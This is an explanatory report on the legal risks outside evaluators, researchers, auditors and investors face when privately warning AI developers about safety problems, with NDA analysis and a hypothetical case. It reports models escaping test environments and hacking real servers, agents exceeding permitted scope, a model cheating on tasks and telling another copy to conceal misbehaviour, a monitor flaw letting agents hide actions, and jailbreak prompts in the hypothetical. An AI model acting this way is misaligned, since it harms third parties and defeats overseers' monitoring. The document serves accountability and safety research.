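# How Outside Parties Can Privately Raise Safety Concerns with AI Developers Without Liability

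## Who warns AI developers in private, and where liability comes from

A private warning is a safety concern that someone outside an AI developer reports to the developer without publishing it. Developers are firms, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train and release general-purpose AI models. Outsiders sometimes find a fault before the developer does. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, worked with OpenAI to look for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two holes, which an attacker could have used to take over the systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI had already released the product, so publishing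 the holes before they were fixed would have given attackers a method they could use.

OpenAI received two warnings in the summer of 2026 about what models did during tests. OpenAI (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular notified it on July 29 that models had reached the public internet from a test environment Irregular had meant to seal off. One model had broken into a real website whose domain name happened to match the name of the test's fictional target. On August 3, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) told OpenAI that agents in one of its tests had gone beyond their permitted scope. UK AISI counted 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. OpenAI published an account of both warnings on August 4.

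It is hard to say how common such events are. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an attack by its agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes his allegation that the attack was one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI responds that every major AI lab has identified the same problem.

No single United States statute governs private warnings. An outsider's legal position depends on any contract that applies and on general laws that legislators and courts made for other purposes. It also depends a good deal on who the outsider is.

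### The four outside parties

A commissioned evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model under an agreement with its developer, whether paid or unpaid. Commissioned evaluators often see a model before the public does, and in forms the public never gets. When the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the final version, a second version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that bars the recipient of confidential information from sharing it or using it for other purposes (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's public post.

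Evaluators go to the developer first mostly because only the developer can fix a model or hold it back before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites safety problems that CAISI and UK AISI found and developers addressed before release. Evaluators may have very little time to find and report such problems. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the GPT-6 Astra model and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. An evaluator who finds a problem on the last day of such a schedule has time for little more than a phone call to the developer.

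Some commissioned evaluators work inside the company, with access to internal systems or employees. These embedded evaluators can examine things no outside test would reach, such as whether the developer's software for monitoring its own AI agents catches misbehaviour. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on what each assessment needs, they can have access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers. An embedded evaluator can therefore learn of faults in the company's conduct as well as in its model, and can also come across trade information unrelated to safety.

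An independent researcher's only agreement with the developer is the public terms of service, a contract every user accepts on opening an account. The researcher sees roughly what a customer sees, which is prompts and answers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers often keep even a model's design, size and training data from outside researchers. But independent researchers are numerous and varied, and they have found many ways around the safeguards of released models. Their reason for warning privately is similar to CAISI's, since anyone who reads a published method for getting around a safeguard can use it. In early 2024, however, the paper reported no settled custom on whether to notify a company before publishing. Some researchers shared findings only with close contacts, which helped neither the developer nor the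 public.

Auditors overlap with evaluators, and people in the field often use the words loosely. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring or describing the properties of a model or an organisation. An audit goes further by checking whether a company's claims are true and whether its practices meet a standard. The frontier AI audits they propose rely on deep access to non-public information, which could include governance records and staff interviews, so an auditor may learn of a safety problem from a committee's minutes without running the model. Auditors warn the company early partly because fairness requires it. Brundage and colleagues would give the company a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting it influence the conclusions. Some of this work is becoming compulsory. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues,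 2026), Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance. Accountants who examine a company's financial statements are also called auditors. They see far less of the models, but securities law gives them their own reporting duties.

Investors usually know least about the technology. Shareholders in a listed company learn about it from the company's filings. Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to list when it began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026); OpenAI was still privately held. Anthropic's prospectus had about 94 pages on risks, in which the company warned that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI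 Incident*. Shareholders can learn little from such a general warning about whether the next model is safe. Large shareholders, and investors in private companies, may learn more from meetings with management or a board seat.

An investor who hears of a safety problem has a motive to raise it privately, because public alarm would lower the value of the investor's stake. Voting may be a weak alternative. At Anthropic, a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so an outside shareholder who wants to change safety practices has to persuade someone.

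### The concern that goes in and the information that comes out

A private warning involves two flows of information, which the law treats very differently. The outsider tells the developer about a concern, and the developer shares confidential information with the outsider, either beforehand, as the access that let the outsider find the problem, or afterwards, in its reply.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reviewed OpenAI's agent monitoring between July 21 and August 11, 2026. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a full internal report of 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive passages. The article mentions no limit on what the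 evaluators could tell OpenAI, only on what they could tell others. OpenAI replied that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, which the evaluators had not verified. A reply of that kind can also be confidential.

An outsider's own findings may also count as the developer's confidential information. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) include the evaluator's work product in OpenAI's confidential information, so a fault found by an evaluator on those terms is confidential as soon as it is discovered. The evaluator can report the fault to OpenAI without disclosing it to anyone who lacks the right to know, but may breach the contract by telling a journalist, a customer or another laboratory.

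Sending the warning carries little legal risk in most cases. The risk comes mainly from how the outsider learned of the problem, what the developer discloses in return, and what the outsider does next, such as publishing, passing the information on or trading shares. The warning itself can still create risk. A message that demands money in exchange for silence can amount to extortion, and a warning copied to a dozen other people is no longer private.

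Developers also have legal worries. Charnock and colleagues report a concern that embedded assessments will uncover improprieties that create reputational or legal risk for the company, and that outsiders will accidentally see valuable information. Both possibilities give a developer reason to tightly control the information it releases, even when it welcomes a safety warning.

### Six sources of liability

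Contract is the most immediate source of liability for anyone who has signed an agreement. A commissioned evaluator who discloses too much may breach an NDA, and an independent researcher may breach the developer's terms of service just by running a test.

Trade secret law applies with or without a contract. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unreleased model weights or a training method could qualify. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and similar state laws, the owner can sue someone who obtains a secret by improper means, or who discloses or uses it in breach of a duty to keep it confidential.

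Computer-access and copyright law mainly affect independent researchers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes how the two laws have discouraged research on social media. It adds that an exemption from section 1201 would not be enough for AI researchers, who could still face liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

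Under securities law, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to trade. A person who trades on material nonpublic information in breach of a duty, or who tips off someone else to do so, can face civil and criminal penalties. A separate rule, Regulation FD, restricts what a listed company may tell selected investors.

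Defamation requires a false statement of fact that damages the developer's reputation and reaches someone other than the developer. A warning sent only to the developer generally doesn't meet the last requirement, and a true warning isn't defamatory.

Negligence means harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care one owed them. This source of liability is easy to overlook because the person suing may have no connection to the evaluator or the developer. In Irregular's case, the test environment was misconfigured, and the owner of an unrelated website suffered the damage. An agreement between an evaluator and a developer can determine who ultimately pays, but it cannot by itself remove an outsider's right to sue.

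Counterparts to these laws include the EU's Trade Secrets Directive and Market Abuse Regulation, and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990.

### Lawsuits, lost access and the worth of a promise

A safe harbor is a promise or a legal rule that conduct meeting stated conditions will not be punished or sued over. Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI researchers need two kinds. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith research from legal action, and a technical one would protect the researcher's account from suspension. They had reason to address suspension separately, since companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. For someone who tests only one company's models, losing the account may be worse than being sued, and winning in court would not necessarily restore it.

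Commissioned evaluators have the same problem on a larger scale. They depend on developers for early access, often for computing power, and sometimes for income. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work about researchers who rely on industry resources and feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even where nobody censors them. The paper treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, but a provider's free credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of company products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies, though it stands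 by its conclusions.

Protection from lawsuits does not stop a developer from declining to invite an evaluator back, which usually breaks no contract and is not otherwise a legal wrong. The risk of losing access weighs most on an evaluator whose warning the developer has ignored and who must decide whether to keep pressing it.

How well a researcher is protected also depends on who gives the protection. A company's promise not to sue researchers binds only that company, not prosecutors or a third party whose server the test damaged. It applies only within its wording and while the company keeps the policy in place. A statute binds everyone it covers, and the company cannot revise it. Under the Justice Department's 2022 policy, federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy does not stop a company from bringing a civil suit.

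Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review of seven major developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside research. According to Klyman and colleagues, several companies had indicated that they would not change their practices until the government compelled them.

### A hypothetical case

A Nasdaq-listed developer in California plans to release a new model in six weeks. It has announced the release month but nothing about the test results.

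The commissioned evaluator is a nonprofit that uses the unreleased model free of charge. It has signed an NDA and needs the developer's written approval before publishing anything. On a Monday it starts a hacking test on a simulated network. The instructions authorise the model to attack only that network, but the evaluator's staff have mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Overnight the model finds a password in a public code repository, logs in to a logistics company's server and copies a file of customer records. It also posts its working notes, which contain the model's internal code name, in another public repository. The evaluator's staff read the logs on Tuesday morning and stop the test.

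The independent researcher comes across the notes on Wednesday. She has an ordinary customer account and no other tie to the developer. She does not use the password or connect to the logistics company's server. To test whether the developer's current public model would behave the same way, she gives it a similar task on a simulated network on her own computer, using prompts that get round its safeguards. The terms of service forbid such prompts. In four of twenty runs, the model tries to leave the network.

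The developer has hired the auditor, a firm bound by a confidentiality clause, to check whether the developer follows its published safety policy. The developer's monitoring software had flagged Monday's session, and an engineer had recorded it as a fault in the evaluator's set-up, rated it minor and closed the entry. The auditor reads that entry two weeks later. The safety policy requires staff to report any action outside a model's authorised scope to a committee of the board, and the committee's minutes contain no report of this one.

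The investor is a fund that owns 2% of the developer's shares. Its manager hears at a conference that something went wrong in testing, and writes to ask the chief financial officer what controls the company has. The officer calls him and says that a model got out of a test and that the release will probably slip by three months. The company has not announced the delay, and the fund has not traded since the call.

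Apart from the fund manager's question, none of the four has yet raised the matter with the developer. No regulator or newspaper has heard of it, and nobody has told the logistics company.

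## What commissioned evaluators may say under their contracts

Commissioned evaluators can freely tell a developer about a fault in an unreleased model, but they usually need the developer's consent to tell anyone else. The public rarely sees the terms of these contracts, though OpenAI published excerpts from its own in November 2025.

OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they come from more than one agreement. In the publication and confidentiality clauses, the evaluator is a "Supplier" that performs services for OpenAI. The third passage lists exceptions for a "Receiving Party" and a "Researcher". An evaluator's contract may contain only some of this wording, so a right in one passage doesn't necessarily limit a duty in another.

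### What counts as confidential

The confidentiality clause covers information about OpenAI's business, products, technology and research that the evaluator receives or comes across during the work. It also covers the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. An evaluator bound by it could not show a journalist the clause that lets OpenAI hold back a report, unless OpenAI had already published that clause.

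The evaluator must keep all of this in strict confidence and use it only to perform services for OpenAI. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a certain kind of prompt makes an unreleased model hide its mistakes, and then builds a test around that prompt for a rival's model. Even if the new test reveals nothing about OpenAI, OpenAI could object that the evaluator had used confidential work product for someone else's benefit. Organisations that test models for several developers therefore have good reason to ask for wording that lets them keep their methods.

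Reporting the fault to OpenAI raises no such difficulty, since OpenAI hired the evaluator to find faults. The excerpts don't limit what an evaluator may tell OpenAI or how bluntly, and they don't require OpenAI to answer.

The publication clause has its own definition of confidential information, which includes OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and any work product that the evaluator created or discovered by using those models. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. The definition also covers individual versions and snapshots, which are copies of a model saved during training.

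A product's release may therefore let evaluators disclose less than it seems to. If OpenAI releases the same version an evaluator tested, that version's outputs are no longer confidential under this definition. But evaluators often test an earlier snapshot or a version without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's post describes cybersecurity and biology testers using models with and without safety mitigations. The public never gets the version without mitigations, so its test outputs stay confidential after the launch.

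### Written approval, and the route around it

Under the publication clause, an evaluator may use its work product for research, academic publication and teaching if the use is non-commercial and discloses no confidential information without advance written permission. The evaluator must also submit the material to OpenAI and obtain written approval "prior to any publication or disclosure". As worded, this requirement applies even to material that contains nothing confidential. Because it covers any "disclosure", it also applies to a private briefing for another laboratory, not only to papers and blog posts.

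The clause sets no deadline for OpenAI's decision and does not specify grounds for refusal. Commercial contracts often bar a party from unreasonably withholding consent, but the excerpts contain no such wording. OpenAI's post describes a narrower practice, in which the company checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy and tries to enable them. It names reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such a check. An evaluator in a dispute could cite that description, but would be in a much better position if the contract contained it.

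The listed exceptions give researchers more freedom by letting them publish non-commercial research without approval if the results come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. An evaluator on those terms who finds a fault before release can wait for the launch, repeat the test on the public version and publish the results.

This works for faults that survive until release, but it comes too late to affect the decision to release. The published account would also have to leave out the most damaging fact, that the evaluator had found the fault and told the company weeks earlier, because the model was not yet public when the evaluator found it.

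### Two years, trade secrets and legal compulsion

Under the same list of exceptions, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after the disclosure of the information in question. The period runs separately for each disclosure, so whatever OpenAI reveals in the last week of a project stays confidential longest.

Two years is a long time to withhold a safety warning. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, a web page listing the firm's tests of models for deception and sabotage, shows assessments of seven OpenAI models between August 2025 and July 2026. At that pace, OpenAI would have replaced a model many times over by the time the evaluator's confidentiality duty expired.

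Trade secrets remain confidential for as long as they are trade secrets. The passage does not specify who decides what qualifies, so an evaluator who publishes after two years risks a court siding with OpenAI. The mere fact that a model lied to its user in a test looks much less like a trade secret than a training method does, although OpenAI might argue that competitors could learn from a detailed account of what caused the lying.

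Other exceptions cover information that is public, that the evaluator already had, or that it rightfully received from someone else. The evaluator may also disclose what it developed independently, but only if the people who did the work had no access to OpenAI's information. The team that found a fault therefore can't gain the right to disclose it by finding it again from scratch.

Finally, the evaluator may disclose what a law or court order requires. It must make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure, try to obtain confidential treatment or a protective order (a court order restricting who may see the material), and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This exception would cover a response to a subpoena but not a voluntary call to a regulator. Separately from the contract, some statutes protect voluntary reports to government despite an NDA.

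The excerpts contain no exception for safety concerns. Under this wording, an evaluator who believes a release would endanger people has the same right to speak publicly as one who wants to publish a routine test score. The full agreements may contain other terms, but OpenAI selected these passages to show evaluators' publication rights, and a safety exception would have been an obvious one to include if it existed.

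### METR's understanding with OpenAI

Developers can be less restrictive in practice than their contracts allow. In a note on its independence, published with its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the evaluation for confidential information and intellectual property, but would not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR wrote that the review did not change its conclusions or tone, or lead to any other change it considered a problem. METR could also freely publish the parts of the evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public.

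METR also says in the note that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. For that reason, METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public can rely on.

OpenAI did approve some unflattering material. METR reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR's main measurement is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, which made the measurement almost useless. METR also described incidents that OpenAI had shared with it, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of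 misbehaviour.

This is decent evidence that the understanding held, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a serious dispute, because METR's overall judgement suited OpenAI. METR concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, and it took OpenAI's detection of the misbehaviour as a reassuring sign about the company's safety practices. Outsiders cannot tell from this case whether OpenAI would have approved a post arguing against the release. OpenAI also had to approve the post in which METR said the review had changed nothing important, although that post did disclose OpenAI's power to block it.

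An earlier case, METR's report on GPT-5, gives some idea of what gets removed. In a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions: details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on August 1, 2025. He wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions. The interim report is itself a private warning channel, because it gave OpenAI METR's preliminary findings about a week before the model's public release.

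Criticism made in private can also become public if the developer agrees to publish a record of it. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst that someone could do by retraining the model for harmful purposes. The assessors recommended changes to the method. OpenAI explained which changes it had adopted, and why it had rejected the others, in its published paper and the model's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release). This allowed readers to judge the company's reasons.

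### Terms at other developers

In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, asked developers about their terms for publishing evaluation results. OpenAI answered that evaluators could publish without approval if they ran their tests independently on a released model. Results from before release were under NDA or needed approval. OpenAI also made the final decision on what appeared in its system cards, though it showed evaluators any summary of their findings before publishing it.

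The answers from Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, look far more liberal. The arrangements it selected included publication without company approval after release, and a commitment to reproduce an evaluator's report in full and without redactions. But it also selected publication after company review, and it declined to name its evaluators. Elsewhere in the survey it wrote that it "intend[s] to share" its model with them, so some of its answers may describe plans. xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing of the model in question before release, so it had no publication terms to report.

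In early 2026 Anthropic asked METR to review its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage. An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the terms. A mutual NDA let Anthropic check the review before publication, mainly to redact sensitive information, and METR could tell readers whether anything had been redacted. Anthropic also had a general power to veto publication. METR attributes the veto to the pilot stage of the process and says it wants developers' future checks to cover only redactions.

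The appendix also shows how the private exchange worked. On February 11, Anthropic shared a draft with a small METR team, which could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a joint chat channel and in comments on the document. METR asked for clarification or further information on more than two dozen points and sent its draft review on February 25. Anthropic revised the report and returned it on March 3. METR then withdrew two objections it had rated significant and six it had rated minor.

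In an ordinary private exchange, the public would not have seen those eight objections. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what METR criticised before Anthropic made its changes. One withdrawn objection was that Anthropic's central argument focused mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as a source of dangerous goals, though earlier stages of training might also produce them. Anthropic's review of METR's text led to one change, a vaguer description of how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor in scale and training.

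METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) has since been harsher about another Anthropic report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR again released an original and an updated review, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish this finding counts in its favour. But Claude Opus 4.6 had already been on the market for about three months, so the case does not show how Anthropic would treat a public objection to a model it was about to launch.

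OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, covers how to design and report tests but does not change these terms. It asks evaluators to state what claim a test supports, which version and safeguards they tested, how much computing effort they allowed, and how they checked for cheating or for signs that the model knew it was being tested. All of this is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", so the contract still determines how much of the recommended detail reaches the public.

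The playbook may be more useful for private warnings. An evaluator can give the developer every item on that list unredacted, and a warning that includes them is harder to dismiss as an artefact of a badly built test. OpenAI gives the example of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, where an apparent 13-hour result fell to about 6 hours after staff examined the successful runs and excluded those in which the model had cheated. An evaluator who raises an alarm without such a check risks having the developer find an error they missed.

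### Declining to give an assessment

An evaluator that can't publish its findings may still be able to refuse to vouch for the model. Nothing in OpenAI's excerpts requires an evaluator to give a public opinion. What outsiders can learn from a refusal depends on whether the evaluator can explain it.

Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, Apollo received early versions on January 24 and 26 and found no gross misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But the model often said that it appeared to be in a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo decided that it could learn little without substantial new experiments, which would take a significant amount of time. It added that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment, meaning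 whether the model's aims match those its developer intended. Apollo dates the entry in its own list February 5, twelve days after it first had access.

The refusal therefore concerned Apollo's tests and schedule. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticizes Anthropic for treating as a footnote something that should have caused alarm. The criticism has merit, since a developer that releases a model after an evaluator has found its own tests uninformative does so without the evidence it sought. But the episode does not suggest that Apollo had found a danger it could not disclose.

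The model's awareness of being tested did not make a refusal inevitable either. Apollo had published findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 despite strong signs of such awareness, and in May 2026 it published findings on Meta's Muse Spark, which had the highest rate of awareness it had observed. UK AISI tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days and reported results with a list of reasons to be cautious about them. In its tests, the model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models, although it was better than they were at distinguishing tests from real use. Evaluators evidently differ on how uncertain a result can be and still be published.

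Readers know Apollo's reason because Apollo helped write the summary and Anthropic published it. Without the developer's consent, an evaluator under an NDA might be unable to say anything, and outsiders could not tell whether the cause was a frightening result, a full calendar or a disagreement over fees. They would notice the silence only if the evaluator normally reports on that developer's models.

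Evaluators can reveal confidential information by staying silent. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff against confirming that they do not have access to a model, because if they deny having access to one model, their silence about another suggests that they have it. The policy also says that staff can easily slip up by betting on public prediction markets about matters on which they may have inside knowledge. Staff may not use non-public information to comment on a developer, but they may point out, for instance, that its published safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. If an evaluator agreed with a journalist beforehand that silence would mean bad news, the developer could reasonably call the silence a disclosure.

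An evaluator that wants to be able to decline to give an assessment in a way the public will notice should negotiate this before testing starts. It could ask for the right to announce that it is testing a model and, later, to state that it is giving no assessment. Anthropic let METR announce its review of the sabotage report while the review was still under way, which would have made it obvious if no verdict had followed.

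### Should developers review reports before publication?

There is a strong case for letting developers do some review of evaluators' reports before publication. Evaluators can reveal secrets without realising it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can be enough to work out details of its size and internal design, so a chart that looks harmless to the evaluator might help a competitor. Evaluators who can retrain a model or examine its safety filters also learn how to defeat them, and publishing that knowledge could help an attacker. METR considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks, because the check lets developers share technical details they might otherwise withhold.

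Developers can also correct mistakes in a review. METR at first had a significant objection to Anthropic's evidence on whether its training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic privately supplied more results from an automated scan of those tasks and information about a human review, and METR reduced the objection to a minor one. The exchange made METR's review more accurate. Anthropic needed to be able to comment on the draft for this to happen, but it didn't need the power to stop publication.

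That distinction weakens the case for a veto. A right to redact protects secrets and keeps attack methods out of print, and a right to comment is enough to deal with errors. A general veto would also let developers suppress a finding because it is embarrassing, which they would be tempted to do because they fear for their reputation.

A veto also reduces the value of favourable reports. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to increase public trust, because outsiders can verify a company's claims. But readers who know that the company could have blocked a bad report can't be sure that the good ones are representative. Even a developer that has never used its veto can't easily prove that, because a blocked report leaves no public trace.

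Redaction raises a smaller version of the same problem, because a developer might black out the passage on which the evaluator's objection depends. In the Anthropic review, METR read the unredacted report and told the public whether the missing passages mattered. It considered the scope of the redactions, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any redacted passage was material to METR's disagreements. METR judged that disclosing the five redacted passages would do Anthropic some harm without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought some information in one passage could have been disclosed with little harm. Readers have to trust METR on this, but that is better than having to trust the company about its own redactions.

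The best remaining argument for accepting a veto is that a developer might refuse access without one, and an evaluator with access can at least warn the people who can fix the model. Evaluators who value the private warning more than the public report may reasonably accept those terms. They should describe the arrangement as openly as METR did, since readers will otherwise assume more independence than the contract allows.

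### The evaluator in the hypothetical case

On Tuesday morning, the nonprofit's staff learn from the logs that the model has broken into the logistics company's server. Suppose their NDA contains all the wording in OpenAI's excerpts.

The evaluators can telephone the developer at once and follow up in writing. The message should include the logs, the times, the exposed password and the location of the notes. It should also admit that the nonprofit's own staff left the test environment connected to the internet, even though the logistics company may have a negligence claim against the nonprofit. The developer needs to know that the model reached a real server through an open connection rather than by breaking out of a sealed environment, because the two faults need different fixes. The developer's monitoring software has also flagged the session, so a misleading account might be discovered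 the same day.

Anyone on the internet can now read the model's code name in the public notes. The confidentiality clause exempts information in the public domain only if it became public through no fault of the evaluator. Because the nonprofit's own mistake made the code name public, it may have to keep treating the name as secret even though strangers can discuss it freely. The developer may also say that the nonprofit has already broken its duty to take reasonable steps to protect confidential information. Telling the developer quickly at least gives it a chance to have the notes taken down, which would limit the harm and therefore the size of any claim.

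The nonprofit needs to warn the logistics company urgently, because other people can find the same password. On its first call with the developer, it should ask for written consent to send the company a short notice. It only needs to tell the company that an automated security test accessed its server on Monday night, and to identify the password used and the file copied. The notice can leave out the developer, the model and the fact that the model is unreleased.

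If the developer delays, the nonprofit must decide whether to send the short notice itself. The password was already public, and the customer records belong to the logistics company. But on a strict reading of the NDA, the log-in was an output of a non-public model, so even a two-line notice would disclose confidential information. The NDA permits disclosures required by law, so the nonprofit's lawyer should check whether a data-breach law requires notice from whoever holds the copied records. Even without such a law, the developer would struggle to show what it lost from a notice that did not identify it, and American courts can refuse to enforce a contract term that violates public policy. The nonprofit could still lose, but the risk of a lawsuit over the notice seems small compared with the risk of leaving the server open.

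Publishing an account of the incident is much harder. The nonprofit needs written approval, which the developer can withhold until well after the launch in six weeks. Once the model is out, the nonprofit can repeat the test on the public version, this time in a properly sealed environment, and publish the result as non-commercial research. If the developer has fixed the fault by then, the new test won't reproduce it. If the developer cancels the release, there will be no public version to test, and the nonprofit will have to wait for the developer's consent or for the two years to run out.

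In the meantime, the developer may want to list the nonprofit in its system card among the organisations that tested the model. The nonprofit can refuse to endorse any summary that omits Monday's events, and it can ask the developer to print a sentence saying that the nonprofit gave no assessment and why. The developer can decline, but it would then have to publish the card without the nonprofit's endorsement or describe the testing in terms the nonprofit had told it in writing were misleading.

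## Evaluators who work inside AI companies

An outside tester can see how a model behaves, but an embedded evaluator may also learn why it behaves that way and whether the company already knew about it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and speak directly to staff. Anthropic expects them to verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments.

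Training records help evaluators interpret a good test result, which can have more than one explanation. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley, chief of staff at the nonprofit Palisade Research, on tests of whether a model resists being shut down. He argued that only access to material such as training data and evaluation logs can show whether the developer trained the model to do well on that particular test. Early access also helps, because developers used to bring in outsiders shortly before a public launch, too late to catch misbehaviour during training or in the company's own use of the model.

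An evaluator learns from conversations with staff which records to ask for. "They tell you what you're missing," says Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

The developer gets more control in return, because the evaluator works in its building and on its machines. When METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's agent monitoring in the summer of 2026, their two researchers worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", Reuters reported. They also could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the public summary. An outside tester usually keeps its own logs, but an embedded evaluator leaves the records with the developer and may be unable to check them if the two later disagree about what they showed.

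### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave outsiders an early chance to work this way after a serious incident. METR had asked for more than this, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

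OpenAI agreed to a narrower inquiry. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presented the results on August 26. Wijk and Cotra were METR employees, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, was working for METR under contract. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Redwood's web version of the report gives the dates as June 26 to July 13. Either way, the scope left out much of an episode that lasted about two months. OpenAI's own report covered the whole period, but in less depth, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

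The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but Reuters reports that the work grew to six days over three visits. The researchers told OpenAI that there were gaps in the transcripts, which recorded what the agents had written and done. They received a more complete set only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original two days, they would have drawn their conclusions from incomplete records.

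They still had far more material than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They wrote in their report that these agents' judgement was significantly worse than that of human researchers. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' own reasoning. With more time on site, the researchers could have checked more of the transcripts themselves.

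OpenAI then redacted the report. According to the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. By contrast, METR had said in June that OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation did not affect the evaluation's tone.

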